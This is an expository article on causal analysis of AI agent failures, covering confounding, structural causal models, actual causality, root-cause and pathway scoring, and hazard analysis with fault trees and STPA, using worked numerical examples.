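# Causal analysis of failures in AI systems and the limits set by missing data

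## The basic ideas of causal analysis applied to an AI failure

Causal analysis of an AI failure means finding out what caused the failure and what would have prevented it. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) traces the methods to the statistics of the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since added to them, often to answer questions such as whether a drug works. Engineers now use them on AI systems, especially agents. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time.

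An agent's operators usually have a log that records the events of each run in order. But a causal claim is always partly about what would have happened had something been different, which the log does not record.

### A search tool that looks harmful

Take an invented agent that answers research questions. On each task it may use a search tool or answer from memory. Half its tasks are hard, and it uses the tool on 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. Over 1,000 tasks the log comes out like this:

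| Difficulty | Search tool | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | used | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Hard | not used | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Easy | used | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Easy | not used | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The failure rate is lower with the tool than without it on both hard and easy tasks. When all tasks are counted together, however, 125 of the 500 runs with the tool failed, or 25%, compared with 80 of the 500 runs without it, or 16%. The tool looks harmful in these totals only because the agent mostly uses it on tasks that were likely to fail anyway. An engineer who ignores difficulty might conclude that the tool causes failures and switch it off.

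Difficulty is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. In this case the tool does have an effect, and the confounder is strong enough to reverse its apparent direction. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

The repair is to weight each difficulty by its share of all tasks, whatever its share among the runs that happened to use the tool. Write $T$ for the tool (1 if used, 0 if not), $D$ for difficulty and $F$ for failure. The adjustment formula is then

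$$P(F=1 \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_d P(F=1 \mid T=t,\, D=d)\; P(D=d).$$

The notation $do(T=t)$ marks an *intervention*, in which someone sets the variable to a value from outside instead of observing the value it takes. With the tool on every task, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. With the tool on no task, it gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, so the tool reduces failures. The 25% observed for runs with the tool is misleading because 400 of those 500 runs were hard, so the same two failure rates are weighted by 0.8 and 0.2. The agent currently fails on 20.5% of its tasks, and switching the tool off would raise that to 25%.

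The error can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug whose takers survive 74% of the time, against 32% for everyone else. Yet survival would be 25% if all patients took the drug and 40% if none did. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that occurs only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and it harms patients without that resistance.

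### Graphs and structural equations

The engineer decides to adjust for difficulty based on a *causal graph*, not the table of counts. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects, normally without loops. The graph for the search tool has three arrows: difficulty → tool use, difficulty → failure, and tool use → failure. As *Causal Models* points out, whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the engineer adds a variable for the quality of the pages retrieved, some or all of the tool's effect on failure will run through it.

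The graph's assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out. This one assumes that difficulty is the only thing that affects both tool use and failure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most of this field, derives the same formula from a graph of this shape in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), and notes that the data cannot test the graph. If the agent also searches more when a question is vague, and it fails more often on vague questions, then the 17.5% is wrong, and no quantity of logs on these three variables would reveal the error.

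A causal quantity is *identified* when the stated assumptions and the available data determine a single value for it. The failure rate under $do(T=1)$ is identified here, given the graph, a log that includes difficulty, and an agent that sometimes searches and sometimes does not at each level of difficulty. If the log omits difficulty, the data no longer determine a single failure rate, though they may still confine it to a range. More runs improve the estimate of an identified quantity, which may be very poor with only ten, but even a million runs will not identify a quantity that the assumptions leave open.

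A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A *structural causal model* supplies the how. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, it has four parts: the variables the model explains, background variables that it does not explain, a function that sets each explained variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The search agent needs three functions, the structural equations:

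- $D = 1$ (hard) if $U_D < 0.5$, otherwise 0.
- $T = 1$ if $U_T < 0.2 + 0.6D$, otherwise 0.
- $F = 1$ if $U_F < r(D,T)$, otherwise 0, where $r(D,T)$ is the failure rate in the matching row of the table.

The three $U$s are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They stand for everything the causal model leaves out, such as the wording of the question and the random sampling of the language model's words.

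Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations have a direction, since the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Under $do(T=1)$, the second equation becomes $T = 1$, which erases the arrow from difficulty to tool use. *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill whose flame someone forces to low by hand while the gas knob is set to high. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays at high, because an intervention changes only what is downstream of it.

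Using the tool on every task instead of on none lowers the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points. This is the tool's *total effect*, the change an intervention makes by all routes. A *direct effect* is the change it makes while chosen intermediate variables are held fixed. Retrieved pages might add so much text that the model loses track of an instruction, so the tool could do some harm by that route while doing more good by another. The total effect is what an operator needs to decide whether to keep the tool, but finding out whether shorter pages would help requires separating the routes.

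### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each needing information of a kind that the levels below it lack.

*Association* concerns whether one observation helps predict another. Runs that used the search tool failed more often than runs that didn't (25% against 16%), so a reviewer with time to check only some of the agent's work should start with the runs that used it. These figures alone do not show whether the agent should stop using the tool.

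*Intervention* concerns what would happen under a change, such as whether fewer tasks would fail if the agent always searched. Most decisions about repairs belong at this level. An experiment answers the question directly by randomly deciding, for each task, whether the agent may search, and then comparing the failure rates. Randomizing removes the link between task difficulty and searching. The adjustment formula answers the same question without an experiment, but it relies on the graph being correct.

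A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. For example, if a run used the tool on a hard task and failed, we can ask whether that run would have succeeded without the tool. People investigating an incident usually ask this kind of question, and failure rates alone can't answer it, even when they come from an experiment.

Two possible mechanisms for hard tasks show why. In both, a task fails without the tool when its hidden number $U_F$ is below 0.40. In the first, a task fails with the tool when $U_F$ is below 0.30, so every task that fails with the tool would also have failed without it, and the tool causes none of these failures. In the second, a task fails with the tool when $U_F$ is above 0.70, so every task that fails with the tool would have succeeded without it. Both mechanisms give failure rates of 30% with the tool and 40% without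 it. A coin-toss experiment that tries each task once, under one condition, therefore cannot distinguish them, however many tasks it includes. The tool could have caused any share of the failures that occur with it, from none to all.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which two models predict the same results for every experiment but imply opposite answers about whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. They also prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete data at one level cannot answer every question at the next. Answering the remaining questions requires extra assumptions, and a causal graph is one way to state them.

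The same confusion of levels occurs in research on the insides of neural networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the case of a model refusing a harmful request. Finding internal activity that predicts refusal is association. Changing that activity and seeing the refusal rate change is intervention. Asking which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with is counterfactual. A common technique, *activation patching*, replaces the output of one part of a network with that part's output on another input and measures how the answer changes. This gives evidence from interventions, but papers often report the result as if that part were the only mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified claims by verbs such as "encodes",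 so this measures loose wording more than false results.

### Root causes, pathways and whole-system failures

The search example has one decision and one outcome. Real agents take many steps, several of which may look wrong. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how to run such systems, describes a group of agents in which one changes a data format. A second agent's call to an outside service then fails, and so does a third agent that is supposed to verify the work. Monitoring flags all three agents. The *failure pathway* is the chain or network of events through which one or more causes produce a failure, and here it consists of these three events. A *root cause* is an event or faulty mechanism that starts a failure pathway and is not itself explained by earlier faults. Here the root cause is the format change, so repairing only the verifier would leave the format broken.

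Finding the root cause of a failure and finding the pathway by which it spread are separate tasks. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose faults in cloud-computing systems, and it requires separate answers for the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread. A diagnosis might well identify the right component but get the path wrong, which matters to anyone who hopes to block the path at a later point.

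*Failure attribution* means naming the agent or step in a recorded run that caused its failure. The step named may not be where the error began. *DeFA* (2026), an automated attribution method, looks for the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In one of its worked cases, the error passes from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and the method selects step 16, as does the benchmark's answer key. Step 16 is a sensible target for a repair, but the error starts at step 12. The method also uses a language model to judge from the log whether the correction would have worked, and does not rerun the agent to check.

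Many failures have no single cause. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, criticizes most attribution methods for assuming one cause and one effect. Suppose the search tool returns an outdated page after someone has disabled the program that checks dates. The agent gives a wrong answer, though either condition alone would have been harmless. Together, the two conditions form a *sufficient explanation*, a smallest set of conditions that reproduces the failure when the other conditions are removed. Each one alone is a *necessary explanation*, a smallest set of conditions whose removal from the failing case prevents the failure. Which condition counts as "the cause" depends on the formal definition used.

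The outdated page is a fault in one component. If the date checker had been running, it would have caught the page and the system would not have failed. A system can also fail when every component works as specified. Suppose a search tool writes dates with the day first and a booking tool reads them with the month first, each as its manual states. A trip on 3 April becomes a trip on 4 March. Both components pass their own tests, and the failure lies in how someone joined them. Interactions between components also complicate repairs. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) warns that correcting one agent often changes the behaviour of others in unforeseen ways. The test of a repair is therefore the failure rate of the whole system after the change.

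### What can be rerun and what cannot

Pearl notes that medical researchers cannot take subjects who received a drug and run them again without it. The operators of an AI agent can often do the equivalent, because a trained model is a file of numbers that they can copy. They can remove the search tool and give the copy the same task a hundred times. They can also use *replay*, which means restoring a recorded run at some step and continuing it, with or without a change. They can even alter single values inside the network, which nobody can do to a patient with comparable precision.

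A rerun does not fully establish a counterfactual, because it makes new random draws. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the task fails in 35 of 100 runs without the tool, the investigator has learned its failure rate under that intervention, but not what would have happened in the original run.

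*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to change part of a model's text while keeping the randomness in sampling the same. Its sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Saving the state of the random number generator at every step makes it possible to change a word and regenerate the rest with the original random numbers. Reusing the initial random seed is not enough, because feeding in a partly written answer changes how many tokens remain to be drawn, so the random numbers no longer match their original positions. The result also depends on the sampler. Different samplers can produce identical probabilities but different counterfactuals, so an investigator who doesn't know the sampler cannot identify what the model would have written.

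The world an AI agent acts on is also random, and no one has a copy of the generator that would let them replay that randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station, and asks what the network would have done if the operator had worded the request differently. Its method reuses the agent's own random draws and infers the network's hidden conditions from the record, with the help of a simplified simulator. Over 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicting data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the full system with the new request. The rerun did worse, even though it used the network itself rather than the simplified simulator, because it met fresh conditions. The network in these tests was an emulator that could be restarted from the same seed, and without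 that there would have been no true answer to compare the predictions with.

Investigators cannot restart a deployed agent in this way. The web pages it searched have changed since, other people have acted on its messages, and the log may include the agent's answer but not the pages it used. The effects of training are even harder to test, because the finished weights contain no record of which documents produced which behavior. To test whether one set of documents caused a fault, an investigator would in principle have to train the model again without them. This requires the original data, which outside investigators seldom have, and for a large model it costs about as much as the first training did.

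## Stating which failure is to be explained and what counts as its cause

The question "what caused this failure?" can mean several things, and what an investigator has to rerun or find in old records depends on which is meant. Knowing a change that would have prevented a failure may not help an investigator reproduce it, and a condition that decided one case may have little to do with how often such cases occur. Two competent analysts can therefore name different causes from the same evidence and both be right, because they are answering different questions.

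### Which runs count as the same failure

A causal analysis first needs a definition of the failure. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) show why in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, using a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track full of obstacles. In one run the car crashes. Without the second obstacle it still crashes, but in a different way. The second obstacle therefore made a difference only if "failure" means this particular crash rather than any crash. Defining the failure by the car's exact path would be too narrow, because then the tiniest change to the scene would count as preventing it.

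The analyst therefore has to decide which runs to group together. Elimelech and colleagues group crashes by the obstacle the car hits. For an agent that books travel, "booked the wrong date" might be a sensible group, narrower than "the task failed" but broader than a group of runs with identical transcripts.

The analyst also decides what to treat as background. In the car study, the shape of the track stays fixed, so it is an unstated part of every explanation. Obstacles that the car's sensors never detected cannot be part of an explanation, since the car could not have reacted to them.

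### One case or a rate, reproduction or prevention

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates what philosophers call *type causality*, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from *actual causality*, which concerns particular events, such as whether David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. For an AI agent, questions of type causality are mostly about failure rates and questions of actual causality about a single run.

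Even a question about a failure rate can refer to two different comparisons. The search agent from the previous section would fail 7.5 percentage points less often if it always searched than if it never did. But it already searches on half its tasks, so switching the tool off would raise its current failure rate by only 4.5 points. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) distinguishes comparing exposure with no exposure from comparing the current population with one without the exposure. An operator considering whether to remove something usually wants the second comparison.

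The main choice in explaining a single failure is whether to look for what would reproduce it or what would have prevented it. A developer who has seen a rare crash once wants the conditions that bring it back in order to test a fix, while an operator wants the smallest change that would have stopped it.

### Where the "but for" test fails

In a single case, lawyers count A as a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. This test works when there is one fault. It also works when a failure needs two faults together, because removing either one prevents the failure.

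The but-for test breaks down when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, and either would have burned the forest down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither is a cause. The same problem arises when an agent reads the same false price on two websites and either one would have misled it.

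A different problem arises when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. The test therefore does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, though her rock plainly broke the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality repairs the test by using a structural causal model of the case. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

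1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing the events would have changed the outcome, if need be while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of events meets the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols it is

$$Y_{do(X = x',\; W = w)}(u) \neq y.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $y$ is the value it actually took, and $u$ stands for the background values in this case. The suspected cause is $X$, $x'$ is some other value for it, and $W$ is the set of variables held at their actual values $w$. The formula means that the outcome would have been different if $X$ had been $x'$ and $W$ had stayed at $w$.

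In the bottle case, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. There is no fact we could hold fixed that would make Billy's throw matter in the same way. In the fire case, the outcome changes only if both the match and the lightning change, so the two together are the cause and each is *part of a cause*.

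Halpern also considers two companies that pollute a river, A with 100 kilograms and B with 60. The fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant was enough to kill them:

| Lethal amount | Company A (100 kg) | Company B (60 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | a cause | a cause |
| 80 kg | a cause | not a cause |
| 50 kg | part of a cause | part of a cause |

The result in the 80-kilogram row is uncomfortable because the law would usually hold B partly responsible. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition let the analyst imagine other variables at values they did not have. Under those versions, B is a cause at 80 kilograms if and only if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, which seems an odd thing for B's guilt to depend on. Halpern knows of no way to prove that one definition is right, and defends the 2015 version as simpler and better on most of the standard puzzles.

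The verdict also depends on the variables in the model. Suppose the forest-fire model includes variables for whether the fire started by match alone, by lightning alone or by both. An analyst can then hold "match alone" and "lightning alone" at "no", their actual value, and the lightning becomes a cause in its own right, even though the fire is the same. An investigator's report should therefore give the causal graph along with the cause.

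Papers on tools for debugging agents often cite Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation as their basis, but the tools use the simpler "but for" test. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, cites Halpern and Pearl but gives a step a score of 1 if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success when all later steps are rerun. Because this tests one step at a time, two errors that would each have made the task fail on their own can both score 0.

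### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice between reproduction and prevention into two things an engineer can compute. In its model of the simulated car, each obstacle has a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if absent. An outcome variable is 1 if the car crashes as it did in the original run.

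The search for a sufficient explanation starts from an empty track and looks for obstacles that bring the crash back. The search for a necessary explanation starts from the full scene and looks for obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. Neither set may contain an obstacle it could do without. A failure can have several explanations of each kind. With two faults, the two kinds of explanation mirror each other:

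| | Sufficient explanations | Necessary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Failure needs both faults | both together | either one |
| Either fault is enough | either one | both together |

No obstacle's presence depends on another's, so holding the others at their actual values changes nothing. If removing obstacles is the only change allowed, a necessary explanation is therefore the same as an actual cause in Halpern's 2015 sense.

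In Yaacov and colleagues' example track, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene does not prevent it. An engineer who knew only about the first set might move obstacle 3, expecting that to fix the problem, and see the same crash. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent the crash, although those two alone on an empty track do not cause it. Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, but only a simulation can show whether removing it would prevent the crash, because a third set without it might also be sufficient.

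Removing an obstacle outside every sufficient set can also prevent a crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, describe a scene in which the only sufficient set is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing any one of these three prevents the crash, but so does removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5, presumably because those two help steer the car onto the path where it meets the other three. The paper gives each of the five a score of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance of the smallest shift in the scene that involves that obstacle and changes the outcome. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, while obstacles 0 and 5 score 0.36 and 0.38.

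Testing every subset of obstacles soon takes too much computation, so Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation to find necessary explanations. Their algorithm first tries 50 random changes to the scene and keeps the smallest sets of obstacles that altered the outcome. It gives each obstacle a *degree of responsibility*, 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set containing it, so an obstacle that matters only together with one other gets 1/2. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and searches within the removed group for a smaller set that also changes it. A poor ranking slows the search but cannot produce a false explanation, as long as clearing the whole track would prevent the crash.

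The tests covered 15 track designs in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The algorithm was not allowed to remove the obstacle the car had hit, because that answer would be trivial. It needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. On one design with 18 obstacles the count fell from 447 runs to 97, and on another with 19 it fell only from 340 to 324.

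In a second test, each method had to find a repaired scene, as close as possible to the original, in which the crash no longer happens. The new method used a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in them. It was compared with random search and DeCaF, an earlier method that uses simulated passes and failures to learn where a nearby pass is likely to be. In the simpler simulator, both random search and the new method succeeded every time, so success rates there don't show an advantage for the new method over random search. On the harder simulator's straight track, with 16 to 19 obstacles and 100 runs per crash, the new method succeeded in 70% to 80% of cases, random search in 30% to 45% and DeCaF in 15% to 30%.

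The new method also made smaller repairs. With 400 runs on one 19-obstacle design, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 for the new method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. DeCaF came closer than the new method in one of the 75 settings.

The definition of a necessary explanation counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so an engineer applying it to an AI agent should check that the repaired run succeeds. The definitions also assume that the same scene always produces the same run. An agent that samples its words at random may fail in 60 of 100 reruns, so the analyst has to decide what failure rate counts as reproducing the failure.

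### Explaining a rare failure by its pathway

Neither kind of explanation takes account of how unusual each condition was. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, put rarity at the centre. They start from an *explanation score*, which measures how far some root causes $R$ account for a rare target event $t$:

$$\mathcal{E}_{R \to t} = 1 - \frac{\log P(t \mid do(R))}{\log P(t)}.$$

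Here $do(R)$ means making all the root causes happen. The score is 1 if this makes the target certain, 0 if it leaves the target's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the target less likely. The logarithms make the score depend on how many times more likely the target becomes, which suits events with tiny probabilities.

An explanation that names a whole series of events should make all of them likely, not just the last. The *pathway explanation score* therefore replaces the top of the fraction with the probability that every event in the pathway happens, given the root causes:

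$$\mathcal{E}^{K}_{R \to t} = 1 - \frac{\log P(\text{all events in the pathway} \mid do(R))}{\log P(t)}.$$

Haghighat and Janzing work through an abstract chain of four events, each possible only if the one before it has happened. To make it concrete, imagine an agent that orders supplies:

- A supplier's page shows a wrong price, on 1 task in 1,000.
- The agent copies the price into the order, which it always does.
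- A checking program passes the order, which happens to 1 wrong price in 1,000.
- A manager approves it, which happens to 1 such order in 100.

A wrong order goes out with probability 1/1,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100 million. Every event in the chain passes the "but for" test, so that test cannot rank them. The pathway score can:

| Events named as root causes | Probability of the remaining events | Score |
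|---|---|---|
| wrong price | 1 in 100,000 | 3/8 |
| wrong price, missed check | 1 in 100 | 3/4 |
| wrong price, missed check, approval | 1 | 1 |

The 3/4 comes from $1 - \log 10^{2} / \log 10^{8} = 1 - 2/8$. Copying the price adds nothing to the score because the agent was doing what it always does. The missed check is in the middle of the chain, but it counts as a root cause because nothing before it made it likely. According to *Probability of Root Cause* (2026), many methods overlook such causes because they equate a root cause with a starting point of the graph.

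Naming more events never lowers the pathway score, and naming all of them always gives 1, so a list can score high just by being long. Haghighat and Janzing prefer the shortest list of root causes that scores reasonably close to 1. Whether the manager belongs on the list is a matter of judgment. A 1-in-100 approval is not very surprising compared with a 1-in-100-million failure, but a company might still want to know why anyone approved the order.

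A causal chain can also be weak when each of its links scores well. Suppose event A happens once in 100 million runs and leads to B one time in 100, and B cannot happen without A. B then happens once in 10 billion runs, and A explains it with a score of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Suppose also that B always leads to C, so that link scores 1, but that C happens for unrelated reasons in 1 run in 100. The pathway from A to C then scores about 0, because the chance that A leads through B to C is no better than the chance of C anyway. The link from A to B scores well because each link is scored relative to how rare its own effect is, and B is much rarer than C.

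The pathway score can also expose weak causal stories that language models write. Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a pathway by which an imaginary American became homeless. The chain ran from untreated schizophrenia to lost jobs, eviction, a lack of family support and life on the streets. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probabilities of the four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and that of long-term homelessness in general at 0.0005. The pathway scored 0.29. The third link was the weakest because eviction does little to explain why the man's parents are dead and his sibling avoids him. The test detects inconsistency between a model's story and its probability estimates, but a high score would not show that either was correct.

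The explanation score can disagree with a "but for" test of a single case, and its designers accept this. Suppose a failure requires both that an agent use its browser, which it does on 1 task in 10, and that an independent glitch occur, which happens once in a million tasks. In the run that failed, removing either would have prevented the failure, but browser use scores 1/7 (about 0.14) and the glitch scores 6/7 (about 0.86). The glitch better explains why the failure happened on this run and hardly any other. An operator who only wants to prevent the failure may still choose to restrict the browser if the glitch is hard to fix.

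### Total and direct effects can name different culprits

In the ordering example, the wrong price affects the final order only through the later events. Its total effect is large, but if the manager looks only at the checker's verdict, the price has no direct effect on the manager's decision when that verdict is held fixed. An analyst who ranks events by direct effect will therefore tend to blame the last step before the failure, while one who ranks them by total effect can trace the failure back to where it started.

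The two effects can also differ in size without either being zero. Return to the search tool, and suppose that the pages it retrieves make the model's input long on half of all tasks, while without search the input is always short. Over the same mix of tasks, suppose the failure rates are:

| | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 25% | 30% |
| Search on | 10% | 25% |

The total effect of search is still a fall of 7.5 points, from 25% to 17.5%, the average of 10% and 25%. The *controlled direct effect*, which fixes the input length at a chosen value, is a fall of 15 points for short inputs and 5 for long ones. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) also describes Pearl's *natural* effects, which set the tool to one condition and the input length to the value it would have had under the other. The natural direct effect is the change from adding search while keeping the input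 lengths of runs without it, again a fall of 15 points. The natural indirect effect is the change from giving runs without search the input lengths that search would have produced, a rise of 2.5 points.

The sum of these natural effects is a fall of 12.5 points, which differs from the total effect by 5 points because of an interaction: a long input does more harm when the tool is on. An operator who knew only the total effect would keep the tool and change nothing else. The direct effect shows that keeping the tool and shortening the pages could bring failures down to 10%.

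Rerunning an agent from a chosen step normally measures a total effect. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that even an irrelevant early step will then seem to matter, because the rerun also resamples the later, decisive step, which may go right this time. Isolating the chosen step's direct effect would require the same random draws in both runs, which is hard once their texts diverge.

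### What each definition costs

| Question | Definition | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Did this factor matter in this case? | "But for" test | one rerun per factor, or many if the system is random |
| What would reproduce the failure? | Sufficient explanation | up to $2^n$ reruns for $n$ factors |
| What would have prevented it? | Necessary explanation | up to $2^n$ reruns |
| How well does this pathway account for a rare failure? | Pathway explanation score | one conditional probability per event, plus that of the target |
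| How would the failure rate change? | Total effect | runs with and without the factor |
| By which route? | Direct effect | the same runs with the intermediate variable under control |

A set of 19 obstacles has $2^{19}$, or 524,288, subsets. Exhaustive searches usually stop long before checking them all because they try small sets first, but the worst case is still a serious problem for any exact method. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, which means that proposed answers are easy to check but no known method is fast on every large case. Under the two earlier definitions, the problem belongs to classes that computer scientists believe are harder still.

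Shortcuts save runs only when the problem is large enough. Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations of 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles, the median exhaustive search took 1,152 runs, while a search that first used 200 runs to rank the obstacles took 399 in total. With only 100 ranking runs, the total rose to 1,261, more than the exhaustive search. With six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed only 64 runs, fewer than the ranking alone.

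The pathway score avoids the search through subsets because, for a fixed set of events, each root cause raises the score by an amount that does not depend on the others. The analyst can pick the root causes that contribute most. Most of the effort goes into estimating the probabilities. In the ordering example, an engineer reading ordinary logs would see the checker miss a wrong price about once in a million tasks, while one who planted wrong prices would see it about once in a thousand.

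## Drawing the causal graph of an AI system

In the simulated driving tests, no obstacle depended on any other, so the causal graph was easy to draw. Most AI systems are harder, because their parts pass data to one another and a fault in one part soon shows up in several. An engineer can get the arrows from four sources:

| Source | What supports an arrow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software architecture | one part reads another's output | undocumented connections |
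| Hazard analysis | experts can explain how one event would lead to another | events nobody thought of |
| Logs | two variables vary together in a way the other variables don't explain | unclear direction, and common causes missing from the log |
| Experiments | changing one variable changes another | cost, and changes that alter more than intended |

### Software architecture

A fault in one module cannot cause a fault in another if nothing the first module produces can reach the second, even indirectly. The architecture can therefore justify leaving an arrow out of the graph, something data can rarely do. But this works only if the engineer knows every connection.

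*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated self-driving car that stopped at the foot of a ramp. The planning software was meant to read the perception software's list of objects around the car, but by mistake it also read the laser scanner's unfiltered measurements, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle. The perception software was not at fault. A graph drawn from the intended design would have had no arrow from the unfiltered measurements to the planning software.

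A causal arrow usually runs in the opposite direction to a call. For example, when a web page calls a product catalogue, a broken catalogue breaks the page. *Causal AI-based Root Cause Identification* (Jha, Rahane and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception. An application server could not connect to its database, whose logs showed that all 70 connections were in use. The database was correctly configured, but a deadlock in the application server had set off a flood of connection requests, which used up the connections and made other services fail too. An engineer who assumed the fault lay in the service that the failed call was meant to reach would have wrongly blamed the database.

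### Fault trees and STPA

Hazard analysis works out on paper how a system could fail, usually before it does. A *fault tree* starts from one failure, the top event, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to basic events. For the search agent whose date checker someone had disabled, a small tree might be:

wrong answer = (outdated page AND date checker off) OR model misreads the page

A fault tree is a causal graph in which each gate is a structural equation. A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but would not be if any event were removed. The minimal cut sets of this tree are the outdated page together with the disabled checker, and the misreading alone. These are the sufficient explanations from the previous section, found here by logic instead of reruns. Engineers can also use the tree to estimate how often the top event will happen,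 given a probability for each basic event.

Fault trees handle joint causes well, but they encourage analysts to think of each part as either working or broken. In the earlier example of the trip booked for 4 March instead of 3 April, both tools worked as documented, so an analyst listing broken parts could easily miss the problem.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, looks at control instead. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps, which for the booking agent might go like this:

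1. Define the losses and hazards. A customer pays for a trip on the wrong date.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback comes back. The customer instructs the agent, the agent commands the booking tool, and search results and confirmations return to the agent.
3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could come from giving it, from not giving it, from giving it too early or too late, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Booking a date the customer did not choose is one such action.
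4. Describe the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. Here, the two tools order the day and month differently.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety scenario and found that it can identify causal factors that less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers carry out STPA. The hazards it lists include emailing a report while errors remain unresolved and failing to log a call to the language model. An unlogged call also leaves a later investigator with no data for that variable.

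According to the same paper, the main obstacle to STPA is the labour it takes. The STPA diagram also needs more work before it can serve as a causal graph, because its arrows stand for commands and feedback and form loops.

### Inferring arrows from logs

*Causal discovery* algorithms infer arrows from data. A common type starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases with the same values of some other variables. For example, if retrieval quality affects the final answer only through a summary, it does not predict the answer among runs with equally good summaries.

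The algorithm can infer some of the directions from a second pattern. Suppose outdated pages and vague questions occur independently, and either can cause a wrong answer. Among the wrong answers, those with an up-to-date page will more often have had a vague question than those with an outdated page. Two independent causes become related when we look only at cases where their common effect occurred, so the algorithm can point both arrows at the wrong answer.

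Independence tests leave the direction of many arrows undetermined. For example, the chains A → B → C and C → B → A produce the same independences, as does a graph in which B causes both A and C. Time stamps can rule out some of these graphs. Basic causal discovery algorithms also assume that the log includes every common cause of the variables it records, which is often false.

### Replacing a module's output with a correct one

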